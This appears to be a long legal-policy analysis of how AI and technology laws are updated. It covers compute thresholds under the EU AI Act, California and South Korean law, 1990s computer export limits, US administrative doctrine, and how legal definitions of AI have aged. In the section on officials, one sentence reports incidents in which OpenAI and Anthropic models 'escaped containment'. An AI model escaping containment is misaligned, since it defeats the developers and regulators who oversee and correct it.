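Article 97, in Chapter XI of the EU AI Act, governs how the Commission uses this power. The Commission must first consult experts from each member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. They can block the delegated act but cannot rewrite it. An objection in Parliament needs a majority of all members, which opponents of message scanning failed to reach in July 2026.

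The power lasts five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, which ends unless lawmakers renew it, this one then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

Article 7 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), gives the Commission a narrower power over the list of high-risk uses. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the existing uses. It could add a new kind of hiring software, but adding a new area would require legislation.

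South Korea's Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree set it at 10^26 FLOP. To meet the test, a model must also use the most advanced technology and have serious effects on people's lives, safety or rights. The cabinet and the president can change the decree without a vote in the National Assembly. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet met the test.

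### How California's rulemaking power became advice

California twice considered letting officials update its definition of the AI models a law covers. *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill, would have required a state agency to revise the definition of a "covered model" by regulation every year, subject to a new board's approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote, in a passage quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

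The bill that followed, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, became law in 2025. Early drafts let the attorney general change key definitions by regulation. Legislators removed this power, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, and instead asked the Department of Technology for an annual report. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them.

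The legislature also kept control of the law's second threshold, which limits the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California statutes usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so even if legislators accept the first recommendations promptly, the change will probably not apply until 2028.

### The delegated act that has not come

The Commission has had the power to update the threshold for more than two years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision.

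In February 2026 the Commission still listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It had put aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission began enforcing the rules in August with the old threshold.

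The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, could have changed the number, but it left Articles 7 and 51 unchanged, so 10^25 still applies. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people, and added two delegated powers to the AI Act. Under one, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where product-safety laws already protect people well enough to relax the AI Act's duties. Under the other, it can update the categories that determine which kinds of AI system each testing body may assess. The first version of these categories includes one for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI".

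The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, so the full legislative procedure took less than eight months. Delegation offers a shorter procedure, but it is of little use if officials don't start it. The duty to update is also vague, because Article 51 sets no date for a review.

The Commission moved faster when it could use guidance. In early 2025, a working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for deciding which models count as general-purpose, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports. The European Commission (2025) raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines, published that July. One model in the guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the proposed threshold but below the final one.

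The Commission made this tenfold change within months, without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to veto it. But the guidelines have less legal force because they do not bind the EU's courts.

### How many models cross the thresholds

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10^26. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models would then cover a large group, including some no longer close to the most advanced.

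Raising the threshold would help only for a while. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for the largest models had been growing four to five times a year. At that rate, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would make up for about a year and a half of growth.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If a legislature wrote this formula into a statute, nobody would have to update the number. But a model's legal status would then depend on what its competitors had built, perhaps in secret, and the law could stop covering a dangerous model just because someone had trained a larger one.

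### What training compute misses

Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with leading models of the time. It used only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

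The compute used to run a model is a larger gap. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first table needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first reasons through a hard problem for 50,000 tokens, it needs a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases. The AI Act's preamble counts computation before release, including the generation of synthetic training data, but not computation by users afterwards.

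CERRE, a Brussels think tank (2025), criticises the threshold for departing from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act. Legislators added the threshold to the draft only after ChatGPT appeared.

Defenders of compute thresholds say that a threshold only selects models for closer examination. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that training compute is the most suitable measure for this first selection. Cohere, which develops AI models, criticises thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* but acknowledges that outsiders can verify compute and that developers can often calculate it early. If the law's application depended on testing the finished model, a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply.

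The AI Act also provides for models that the threshold wrongly includes or misses. Developers of models above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users or its access to tools. These provisions make an outdated threshold less harmful, but each designation takes officials' time.

Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability more directly, by combining a model's scores on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Officials would set the threshold based on an existing model. Such a threshold would have covered DeepSeek-V3. But leading models have since largely solved the tests the study names, including the programming test HumanEval, so officials would have to replace the tests as well as the threshold.

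### An earlier threshold: computer exports in the 1990s

The US government had the same problem with exports of powerful computers. It required licences for sales to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s it treated any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By 1994 it had raised that figure to 1,500, and further increases followed:

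| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers | Licence limit for military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit thus rose 27-fold in a little over six years. Officials waited too long before the 1999 update, and ordinary desktop computers began to reach the old limits. Apple used this as a selling point in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac G4.

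Congress had made updates slower. After it emerged in 1997 that Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, Congress required exporters to notify the government before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in this group. The president could raise that level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about a quarter faster during each wait. In 2000 Congress cut the delay to 60 days.

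Congress had reason to ask for reports. In 1998 its auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the 1995 decision had relied on a study with little empirical support for its main conclusion. Officials also had not analysed what countries of concern might do with the machines. The case shows that officials can update a threshold quickly without analysing the change properly.

Changing the threshold also did not solve the whole problem, because buyers could link many small computers into one powerful system, which MTOPS ratings of single machines did not describe well. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure. The EU's delegated power looks better in this respect because it allows new measures as well as new thresholds. The objection period is less encouraging because, with an extension, it lasts six months. That is about as long as Congress's original wait, and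 at recent growth rates the compute used in the largest training runs would double in that time.

### What American law allows

No federal statute sets a compute threshold for AI models. If Congress set one and let an agency update it, the Supreme Court's recent decisions on agencies would affect how much freedom the agency had. These decisions limit federal agencies, so they did not prevent California from giving a state official the power to update a threshold.

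In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a federal agency's order to pay for observers on their boats, which the statute did not clearly permit. Lower courts upheld the order under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, as they must with the FCC's interpretations after *McLaughlin*.

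But the Court also recognised that Congress may openly give an agency discretion, for instance by authorising it to define a term. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within that authority and given good reasons. The drafting therefore matters a great deal. Compare two invented clauses:

> This Act applies to advanced AI models.

> This Act applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with more than another amount that the Secretary sets by regulation.

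Under the first clause, an agency that chose 10^26 would only be giving its view of what "advanced" means, and a judge could disagree. Under the second, the agency's number would be law if the agency followed the proper procedure and gave adequate reasons. *Loper Bright* is therefore a much greater threat to agencies that stretch old words to cover new technology than to agencies with an explicit power to update a number.

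The major questions doctrine applies when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required "clear congressional authorization" and found none for a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Lowering a compute threshold until it covered thousands of ordinary businesses might count as a major question, but raising it from 10^26 to 10^27 would hardly count, since that would relieve companies of duties.

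A third limit is that Congress may not hand over its legislative power, so it must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has rarely found that a statute lacks one. In 1928, it upheld a statute that let the president adjust tariff rates to match differences in production costs.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) continued this lenient approach. Congress had told the FCC to collect money from telephone companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress should at least have capped the amount. The Court held, by six votes to three, that no cap was necessary because the statute gave enough guidance about what the money was for and how much was sufficient. The dissenters wanted a stricter rule. A statute requiring an agency to keep a threshold at the level that identifies the most capable models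 would probably pass the majority's test.

Under American law, Congress cannot copy the EU's veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress can require an agency to report a change and wait before making it, as it did with computers. To block the change, both houses must pass a measure and send it to the president, who may well have supported the change.

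### Faster officials and their weaknesses

Officials are usually better informed than legislators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and test their models itself. A panel of scientists, appointed in June, also warns it about systemic risks. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which their models escaped containment. A parliament could hardly do such work for every model. Agencies can also act fast when they want to, as the FCC did with AI voices.

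Information and staffing are still weak points. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office still enforces definitions that depend partly on companies' own criteria, including what counts as "frontier" AI. This is one way companies can capture a regulator without improper pressure, because they know more than the regulator does and it adopts their view of the problem. Companies also supply the compute estimates that the regulator relies on.

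France and Germany pushed more openly for a higher threshold, partly to help domestic companies, but Bengio's support shows there were other reasons to revise it. A published method and a record of the evidence would make it easier to tell these motives apart. Erben and colleagues recommended regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. On each review date, the Commission could be required either to propose a new threshold or to explain publicly why the old one still works, which would also address its failure to act.

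The accountability objection is weaker against the EU's procedure than against Brazil's decrees, which add detail to a rule that Congress never passed. In the AI Act, elected legislators set the initial threshold, decided who could change it and kept a veto over changes. But neither Parliament nor the Council can use that veto to make the Commission update an outdated threshold.

American experience gives more reason to worry about reversal. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and told the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May 2025 his administration announced the end of a Biden-era export rule that used the same threshold for the most advanced models.

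An agency acting under a statute could not drop the rule so easily, because it would have to follow the rulemaking procedure and defend its reasons in court. But it could raise the threshold so high that no model was covered. Congress could prevent this by letting the agency set the threshold only within a range, such as 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, and requiring a new law for any change beyond it.

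## How legal definitions of AI have aged

Most AI laws depend on descriptions of what AI is or does rather than on compute thresholds. Officials can measure how outdated a threshold is and correct it with a new number, but nobody can measure how inaccurate a description has become. Since 2011, lawmakers and officials in several countries have rewritten or reinterpreted such descriptions, some of which had become outdated while others were faulty from the start.

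### Nevada defines AI and then stops

Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011. The law defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", and an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.020*, 2011).

The legal scholar Ryan Calo saw the problem while the law was still a bill. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, called the definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular. Automation in driving is a matter of degree, and Calo doubted that legislators wanted the state to test and certify a Lexus that could park itself. Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a later paper by Calo, explains that the enacted wording would have put heavy obligations on cars already on sale.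 A system that brakes to avoid a crash also does a human driver's job. Luxury carmakers protested, according to Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!*

Nevada's motor vehicle department made the first repair. In a regulation published by the Nevada Legislature, it announced that it would interpret "autonomous vehicle" to exclude driver aids such as parking assistance and adaptive cruise control, unless the vehicle also had AI and could perform "all the mechanical operations of driving" itself. The department in effect read the statute down, although it was an agency and nobody had challenged the law's validity. The added test worked better than the statute because it depended on what the car could do, not on whether it resembled a person.

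The legislature followed in 2013, replacing the definition of AI with one of "autonomous technology", which can drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013), lobbyists for the carmakers presented the bill and explained that it excluded the driver aids then on the market. The lobbyists had an obvious interest in this exclusion, but legislators had probably never meant to cover those aids.

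The third version, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), deleted the list of excluded driver aids and referred to J3016, a technical standard from the engineering association SAE International. The standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when alerted. Nevada's law applies to level 3 and above.

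*Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes currently refers to the September 2016 edition of SAE's standard and any later edition that the department approves by regulation. SAE, a private association, revised the standard in 2018 and 2021, but neither revision changes Nevada law unless the department approves it. The legislature still decides which of the standard's levels the law covers.

### The OECD's two definitions

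The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the most widely copied definition of AI in May 2019. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* quotes the definition, which describes an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The member countries revised it on 8 November 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT.

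Three changes mattered most. OECD's *What is AI?* shows that the countries first deleted "human-defined" and wrote that objectives may be "explicit or implicit". Engineers who train a language model to imitate human writing may not know what objectives are implicit in the training data. Second, the countries added "content" to the list of outputs, because an essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Third, they added that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. An OECD (2024) memorandum published the following March clarifies the new text.

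The OECD acknowledges that no clear line separates AI from other software. The public once regarded programs that read printed text as AI and no longer does, although these programs still use textbook AI methods. A law that relied on the everyday meaning of "AI" could therefore come to cover fewer programs even if the technology stayed the same. The OECD chose to define an "AI system", which is more concrete than AI in general. This definition still covers very simple programs, so the OECD expects lawmakers to add criteria for particular uses.

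The OECD's definition is not directly binding, and revising it does not change laws that copied the earlier version. In 2025 Nevada defined AI again, this time to stop software from making final decisions about emergency resources or cutting off power in a disaster. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) uses "human-defined objectives" and omits "content", eighteen months after the OECD had dropped the first and added the second. Legislators probably took the wording from a 2020 federal statute that had borrowed it from the OECD. Open States' *AB 325* (2025) records no votes against the bill.

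The old definition may cause little trouble when a utility lets a chatbot decide which district should lose power, because the utility would be using the chatbot to make a decision and its own instructions would supply a human-defined objective. The definition would fail more seriously in a law about AI-generated pictures.

### The EU drops its list of techniques

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 defined AI more specifically, as software developed with techniques listed in an annex. The annex covered machine learning, methods based on logic and coded knowledge, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. The draft would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act.

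Many governments thought the statistical group was too broad because it could cover software that nobody called AI. In December 2022 the Council proposed to keep only the first two groups, to require some autonomy, and to describe a system as one that "infers" how to reach its objectives. Parliament preferred wording close to the OECD's. By November 2023, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* had reported that the EU was expected to adopt the revised OECD text. Article 3(1) of the final Act largely follows that text and lists no techniques.

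With general-purpose models, the Commission's 2021 definition of AI aged less than the categories built on it. The definition already covered these models, since it included machine learning and listed "content" among the outputs. But the draft's duties depended on a system's specific purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. EU governments started to add rules for such systems in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The final Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model, based on its "significant generality" and its ability to do many distinct tasks.

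Under the new wording, the difficulty is in deciding what "infers" means. The Commission published guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the Act's first prohibitions began to apply. They divide the definition into seven elements and exclude some systems, such as basic data processing, simple prediction from averages, and some uses of linear and logistic regression, which are long-established statistical methods.

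Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to estimate from income, debts and past payments whether an applicant will repay. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would have covered this formula as a statistical method. Under the final Act, credit scoring is a high-risk use only if the formula is an AI system. The bank could argue that it is not by citing the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A regulator could answer that the formula does infer something, because its weights come from past borrowers' data.

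### China's separate rules

China's internet regulator, acting with other ministries, has issued a new rule for each kind of AI service as that service spread, and the older rules remain in force. Its rules on "deep synthesis", dated 25 November 2022, cover the use of "deep learning, virtual reality" and similar algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Listed examples include face swapping, voice imitation and question-and-answer dialogue.

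OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The Chinese definition already covered it, because a chatbot answers questions. But the rules dealt mainly with deception and the misuse of synthetic content, and much less with training data. The regulator published a draft on generative AI in April 2023 and final interim measures in July, less than eight months after the first rules. The measures define generative AI as models and related techniques that can generate content, without naming a particular method. They add duties about the lawful origin of training data and the people who label it. They exclude systems that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China.

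A third set of rules, on labelling, took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put visible or audible labels on much AI-generated material and hidden labels in the file's data. The rules refer to content made with "artificial intelligence technology" but do not define that phrase.

Each later rule depends less on technical terms and is limited to one problem, so the regulator has not had to define AI. The disadvantage is that the rules overlap. A company that runs a public video generator has to read all three sets, and the 2023 measures refer it to the 2022 rules for labelling.

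### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City officials narrowed the definition in Local Law 144 before they began to enforce the law, which the city council passed in November 2021. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a broad list of techniques: machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. But it applies only if the tool produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

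The council left "substantially assist" undefined. In April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules that limit the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

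Suppose an employer bases 40 per cent of an applicant's marks on a software score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on references. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the shares to 35, 35 and 30, the score ties with the interview and the employer no longer needs an audit, though the software may still affect nearly as many outcomes. Applicants cannot see these weights, and many recruiters never write them down.

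The wording of the rules could also age. The rules give scores, tags, recommendations and rankings as examples of a "simplified output". A language model that interviews candidates and writes a page about each, without scoring or recommending anyone, may not fit that term.

In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. Their study, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that the students found bias audits from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. It did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets the definition, so one that posts nothing may use no such tool, use one outside the definition or be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed results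 better than a common warning level for discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results had decided that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints. It had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Constangy's *AI Regulation in Flux* reports that the city promised stronger oversight and issued its first fines in 2026.

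Fines can penalize employers that ignore the law, but they do not change the three situations in the rules. An employer outside those situations still does not have to publish anything. In Colorado, by contrast, the legislature itself reworded the required link between software and a decision when it replaced the state's AI Act.

### Eight definitions compared

The table gives the time from each definition's adoption or proposal to the next change in its text or official meaning.

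| Definition | Year | What it assumed | What changed | Who repaired it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, "artificial intelligence" | 2011 | Only driverless cars took over a driver's tasks | Nothing; cars on sale already did so | The motor vehicle department, then the legislature | Two years to the new statute |
| Nevada, "autonomous technology" | 2013 | A list of driver aids could mark the boundary | Engineers agreed on levels of automation | The legislature | Four years |
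| OECD, "AI system" | 2019 | People define the objectives; outputs are predictions, recommendations or decisions | Generative models spread | Member governments | Four and a half years |
| EU draft, "AI system" | 2021 | A list of techniques separates AI from other software | Governments found the list too broad; general-purpose models needed their own definition | Parliament and the Council | Three years, before it became law |
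| New York City, automated hiring tools | 2021 | Everyone would understand "substantially assist" | Nothing; the phrase was vague | The city's department, which narrowed it | Seventeen months |
| China, "deep synthesis" | 2022 | Misuse of synthetic content was the main danger | Public chatbots raised questions about training data | The internet regulator and other ministries, with a further rule | Under eight months |
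| EU, Article 3(1) | 2024 | "Infers" separates AI from other software | Nothing; the word was unclear | The Commission, with non-binding guidelines | About eight months |
| Nevada, AI in emergencies | 2025 | The OECD's wording of 2019 still applied | The OECD had already revised it | Nobody yet | – |

Changing technology explains only some of these repairs. It clearly contributed to the OECD's revision, the EU's added definition and China's second rule. Nevada's first definition, New York's phrase and the EU's "infers" needed repair because their drafters had not settled what the words covered. Bennett Moses would class these problems as uncertainty or as rules that cover too much, not as obsolescence.

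### Broad words or specific ones

Lawmakers are usually advised to write technology-neutral laws, because broad wording should outlast particular devices. Brookings illustrates the weakness of specific wording with American laws against drone surveillance. Many apply only to "unmanned aircraft systems", so they do not stop police from using a camera robot that climbs the side of a building, although it invades privacy in the same way.

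Bennett Moses argues that neutral drafting can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot make a statute fit technologies nobody has imagined, at least not without weakening some kinds of law. Some technologies also need rules of their own, and nobody would have asked for a law on vehicles running on fixed tracks before railways were possible. She concludes that lawmakers should aim for a neutral legal system, in which courts, agencies and law reform bodies keep adjusting the rules, rather than expect neutrality from a single statute.

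In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Koops showed that people use the word "neutral" for several aims: treating online and offline conduct alike, not favouring one technology, or making a law last longer. A law that lasts because it is abstract may leave people unsure of their duties, so Koops wanted legislators to write abstractly only as far as the law still gave enough legal certainty.

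Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) makes a sharper criticism, based on US copyright law. Legislators who write broadly are making rules for inventions they cannot assess, and judges must later decide whether those rules make sense. *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) is an example. Aereo assigned each customer a tiny antenna and sent them a personal copy of a television broadcast over the internet. The Copyright Act covered transmission to the public by "any device or process". The Supreme Court held that Aereo infringed copyright because it closely resembled the cable companies Congress had brought under the Act in 1976. The Court did not decide how the Act applied to cloud storage. The broad wording had lasted almost forty years, but it gave a company designing such a service little idea of how the Court would rule.

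Finnegan proposes a way to make such decisions more predictable. When an invention fits a statute's words but differs materially from what existed when the statute was passed, judges should look to the "mischief", the problem that led to the law. They would then ask which functions the legislature chose to govern, not what its members would have thought of a machine they had never seen. This method cannot extend a statute to inventions outside its words, such as a robot that doesn't fly when the statute is limited to flying machines.

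Ohm, in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), defends technology-specific wording because it becomes outdated. If a statute lets the police use only one named technique, they must ask the legislature before using a new one, so obsolete wording works much like a sunset clause. Under a technology-neutral statute, the police gain power with each invention without a new vote. The German Constitutional Court objected to the Hessian police law for a similar reason.

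Ohm's argument is strong for state powers, but it supports the opposite conclusion for companies' duties. A company can escape a narrowly defined duty by changing its technique, and then has no reason to ask for a new law. Legislatures would do better to define police powers specifically and companies' duties by function.

The table only weakly supports the claim that broad wording lasts longer. The OECD's functional text lasted four and a half years, and the EU's list of techniques was dropped during the legislative process. But Nevada's first definition was the broadest of all, and it needed repair sooner than any other definition that a legislature rewrote. It did not exclude machines that the legislature never meant to cover. Nevada's 2017 definition of an autonomous vehicle, which is not in the table, has lasted nine years, longer than any definition in the table. It is functional, but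 it covers one activity, has graded levels and lets officials adopt a newer edition of the standard.

The evidence is stronger for the second half of the claim, that broad words leave decisions to someone else. The motor vehicle department decided what counted as an autonomous vehicle, and the Commission explained "infers". New York's department defined "substantially assist", but the decision then passed to employers.

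### No repairs by courts

Courts made none of the repairs in the table. In a case not listed there, the US Supreme Court chose between two readings of the autodialer definition and refused to modernise it. In another, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court replaced its own phrase about bots.

A poor definition rarely violates anyone's rights, so courts seldom have grounds to strike it down. In Nevada and New York, officials also settled the meaning before a dispute reached a judge. Most of these laws are young or bind nobody directly, so courts have had few chances to review them.

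The EU's definition of AI will probably come before the courts. Constangy reports that the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring will now begin on 2 December 2027. If a bank then refuses to comply, arguing that its formula is only logistic regression and not AI, the Court of Justice may have to decide what "infers" means in the definition, and it could disagree with the Commission's guidelines.

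## How fast and how accurately each method updated the law

Lawsuits, expiry dates and rulemaking by officials have each changed a technology law within months, but each has also failed to change one. The table compares the cases by date, with the time from the lawsuit or deadline to the rule change in brackets. For Brazil, that time starts when the appeals reached the Supreme Federal Court, so the people who had sued waited longer than the table shows.

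| Case | Law | Challenge or deadline | Repair | Legislative reply | Did the outdated part change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California wiretapping Act | 1967 | Lawsuit, 2023 | None; a judge read the old clause narrowly in 2025 | Senate Bill 690, September 2026, on a different clause | No |
| US robocall exception | 1991; exception added 2015 | Lawsuit, May 2016 | July 2020 (4 years 2 months) | None | No; the Court removed the newest part |
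| US autodialer definition | 1991 | Lawsuit, 2015 | None; the Court kept the wording in April 2021 | Bills in 2022 and 2026, neither passed by April 2026 | No |
| Hesse police data | 2018 | Complaint, 2019 | February 2023 (over 3 years) | New section, June 2023 | Nothing was outdated yet |
| Hamburg police data | 2019 | Complaint, November 2020 | February 2023 (2 years 3 months) | None needed | Nothing was outdated yet |
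| Brazil, platform liability | 2014 | Appeals, 2017 | June 2025 (8 years) | None; presidential decrees, May 2026 | Yes |
| EU passenger data | 2016 | Lawsuit, 2017 | June 2022 (about 5 years) | Partial, in Regulation 2025/13 | Nothing was clearly outdated |
| India, section 79 | 2008 | First petition, 2012 | March 2015 (over 2 years) | None from Parliament; ministry rules from 2021 | Nothing was clearly outdated |
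| California election deepfakes | September 2024 | Lawsuit, September 2024 | August 2025 (11 months) | None | Nothing was outdated |
| California training data | September 2024 | Lawsuit, late 2025 | None; a judge refused an injunction in March 2026 | None | Nothing was outdated |
| Colorado AI Act | 2024 | Lawsuit, 9 April 2026 | 14 May 2026 (5 weeks), by the legislature | The same Act | Nothing was outdated |
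| Utah AI Act | 2024 | Expiry, May 2025 | March 2025 (before the deadline) | The same Act | Nothing was clearly outdated |
| EU message scanning | 2021 | Expiry, 3 April 2026 | July 2026 (almost 4 months late) | The same regulation | Nothing was clearly outdated |
| US Section 702 | 2008 | Expiry, 12 June 2026 | None; the power lapsed | None by the deadline | No change |
| US ban on artificial voices | 1991 | FCC inquiry, November 2023 | February 2024 (under 3 months) | None needed | The wording still worked |
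| EU compute threshold | 2024 | Power to amend, from August 2024 | None after 2 years 4 months | Amendments of July 2026 left it alone | No |

### Speed

Courts ruled on the disputed provision in nine of these cases. The wait ranged from eleven months for California's deepfake laws to eight years in Brazil. The median wait, in the Hesse case, was more than three years. The political consultants sued on 12 May 2016, according to Leagle's *Am. Ass'n of Political Consultants v. Wilkinson*, and waited over four years for a ruling that did not permit any of their calls.

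Litigation was often the shorter part of the delay. The autodialer definition was 24 years old when Noah Duguid sued over it, and the courts then took six more years. California's wiretapping Act was 56 years old when Doe sued. The courts could not have started sooner, because they have to wait for someone with a claim to sue.

A deadline speeds up a legislature if the government would lose something by missing it. The German court gave Hesse 226 days to amend its law, and the state took 133. The amending law is dated 29 June 2023 (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, *Stellungnahme zur Verfassungsbeschwerde Hessisches Verfassungsschutzgesetz*, 2023). The two deadlines that legislators missed in 2026 put less pressure on them because surveillance and message scanning largely continued. Brazil's Congress had no deadline and has not replaced the Court's rule in over seventeen months.

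Officials were responsible for both one of the fastest updates in the table and one of the longest periods of inaction. The FCC decided how the law applies to AI voices in under three months, while the European Commission has not used its power to change the compute threshold in more than two years. Unless the statute sets a review date, officials with the power to update a law can leave it unchanged indefinitely, whereas a court can postpone a case but must usually decide it eventually.

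### Accuracy

Three of the provisions that courts considered were clearly out of date: California's "in transit" clause, the autodialer definition and Brazil's Article 19. Only Article 19 changed, and the Court had to correct the replacement within a year. In most of the other cases, the objection was that the law allowed or forbade too much, which a litigant could have argued on the day the law passed.

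Legislatures also missed the outdated part, as California's did, or replaced a provision in a hurry. In Hesse the governing parties, the conservative CDU and the Greens, replaced the police data section through a late amendment to another bill. Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief an die Abgeordneten des Hessischen Landtags*, an open letter from a civil rights group, called the procedure undemocratic because outside groups had no chance to comment. Two years later the Greens, now in opposition, asked the state constitutional court to review the section, which they had helped pass and the new majority had loosened in December 2024 (BÜNDNIS90/DIE GRÜNEN im Hessischen Landtag, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025). The section has gone through two versions since the judgment, and opponents have challenged both in court.

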